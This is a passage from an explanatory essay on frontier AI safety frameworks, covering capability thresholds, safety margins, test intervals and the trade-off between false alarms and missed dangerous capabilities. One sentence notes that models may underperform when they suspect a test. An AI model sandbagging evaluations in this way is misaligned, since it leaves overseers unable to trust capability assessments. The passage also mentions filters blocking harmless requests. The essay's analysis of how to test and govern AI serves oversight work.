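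The method also requires researchers to know the precursor in advance, and nobody has identified one for cyberattacks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) warns that the gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about how they do it may widen as models grow. Frontier developers also lack comparable runs in which a capability cannot form, so they could not measure false alarms as Howe did. Howe recommends that they build a collection of such runs, and considers this possible in principle at any scale.

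### Thresholds, margins and test intervals

AI companies write safety frameworks that describe which levels of capability they consider dangerous and how they will respond. A safety margin is the distance between the level that triggers a response and the level that is dangerous. It has to be large enough to cover the progress models make between tests.

That progress is easy to estimate if the trend is steady. If time horizons double every 4.7 months and the odds of success rise in proportion, the odds grow about 1.6-fold in three months and 2.4-fold in six, so a 1% success rate would reach about 2.4% by the next six-monthly test. But the success rate for Firefox exploits probably rose more than 25-fold between two models whose results Anthropic published a month apart, so a margin based on the trend would have been far too small.

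Anthropic originally used a sixfold buffer in scale between its current models and a dangerous capability. This buffer should work if models are tested at every fourfold increase in scale, because a model just below the alarm level at one test would be only four times larger at the next. However, the tests must detect a capability six times ahead in scale, and the best early prediction by Snell and colleagues reached only 4.3 times ahead.

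Anthropic dropped the sixfold requirement in October 2024 because it could not say with confidence how large the buffer should be. It also extended the maximum interval between tests from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush. Anthropic considered the risk minimal at the time because capabilities were improving "more smoothly with scale". Anthropic's May 2025 policy still allowed it to release a model without stronger safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. This approach suits capabilities that change gradually. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed as a limitation that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

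The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) listed as current in early December took effect in July and contains no numerical margin. The company promises a risk report every three to six months and a separate analysis whenever it releases a significantly more capable model. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Analyzing new models in addition to issuing scheduled reports makes sense if capabilities can jump, but the extra analysis depends on somebody noticing the jump.

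Most of the policy's thresholds describe what a model could do, such as significantly help someone with basic technical training produce a chemical or biological weapon. One criterion for automated research is a doubling in the pace of AI progress, which a gradual trend could eventually reach. The policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, which Mowshowitz finds odd.

Without numerical limits, much depends on judgement. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6. The model had reached the ceiling on most of the company's tests of autonomy, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Testers can see a capability approaching only if their tasks are neither too hard nor too easy.

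OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological, chemical and cyber capabilities, among others. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a "Critical" one could create unprecedented routes.

OpenAI's use of the framework suits either account. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in its upcoming model, Astra, based on expert assessments and internal tests from the previous few days. If a company has to respond whenever it cannot rule out a capability, it can no longer avoid responding just because the model failed a handful of attempts. The outcome still depends on how much evidence the company requires. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique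 of the 2025 version, objects that the framework says very little about the tests themselves.

In its 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind based its safety margin on the time between tests. It used alert thresholds to flag when a model might reach a dangerous level of capability before the next round. This works well for gradual change if the company estimates the pace correctly, but not for a skill that appears without warning.

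The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, asks signatories to allow a safety margin for uncertainty in their assessments and to run lighter tests at chosen points during development. Tests during training would help whether capabilities develop through overlapping strategies or in discrete steps, because they can catch successes that are rare at first but become common before release, and can narrow down when a sudden change occurred.

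Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that thresholds need margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. They examined twelve companies' frameworks before Anthropic rewrote its own in 2026, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Without that definition, outsiders cannot judge whether a margin is large enough.

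*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) points out that better measurement would allow smaller margins. A tester who can rule out success rates above 0.1% needs a smaller margin than one who can rule out only rates above 26%. But if a skill can go from absent to reliable between two tests, no margin in the success rate will help, and developers need safeguards in place before they see the capability.

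### The costs of false alarms and misses

How much evidence a developer needs depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. Suppose stronger safeguards cost $10 million if they are unnecessary, and releasing a dangerous model without them would cause $1 billion of damage. The safeguards are then worthwhile if the odds that the model is dangerous are above 1 to 100.

Suppose also that the developer starts with a 20% probability that the model is dangerous. If strategies overlap, a dangerous model might succeed on only 1% of attempts. Ten failures would then lower the probability only to 18%, and the developer would need about 320 failures in a row before the safeguards were no longer justified. If skills are discrete, a dangerous model might succeed half the time, and five failures would be enough. A developer who is unsure which account is right should plan for the larger number of attempts.

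These calculations assume that the model performs as well as it can, but models may underperform when they suspect a test.

False alarms also burden users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 explains that the company chose a wider safety margin because of the model's stronger cyber capabilities, so its filters still block some harmless requests. A company that finds its own alarm too burdensome may be tempted to change the threshold. Mowshowitz expects leading developers to reword a threshold or find another way around it if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He accepts that rules sometimes need to be loosened, but thinks companies should need much stronger reasons to do so, especially when a release is pending.

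A less disruptive approach is to respond first with more testing. In 2024, Anthropic replaced a threshold for autonomous capabilities with a checkpoint that called for further evaluation and faster preparation of safeguards instead of automatically triggering stricter rules. Similarly, after one unexplained success in 300 attempts, testers could read the transcript, run a control with the flaw fixed, and tell the model to use the suspected method. They could do this within days, while the developer holds back the release.
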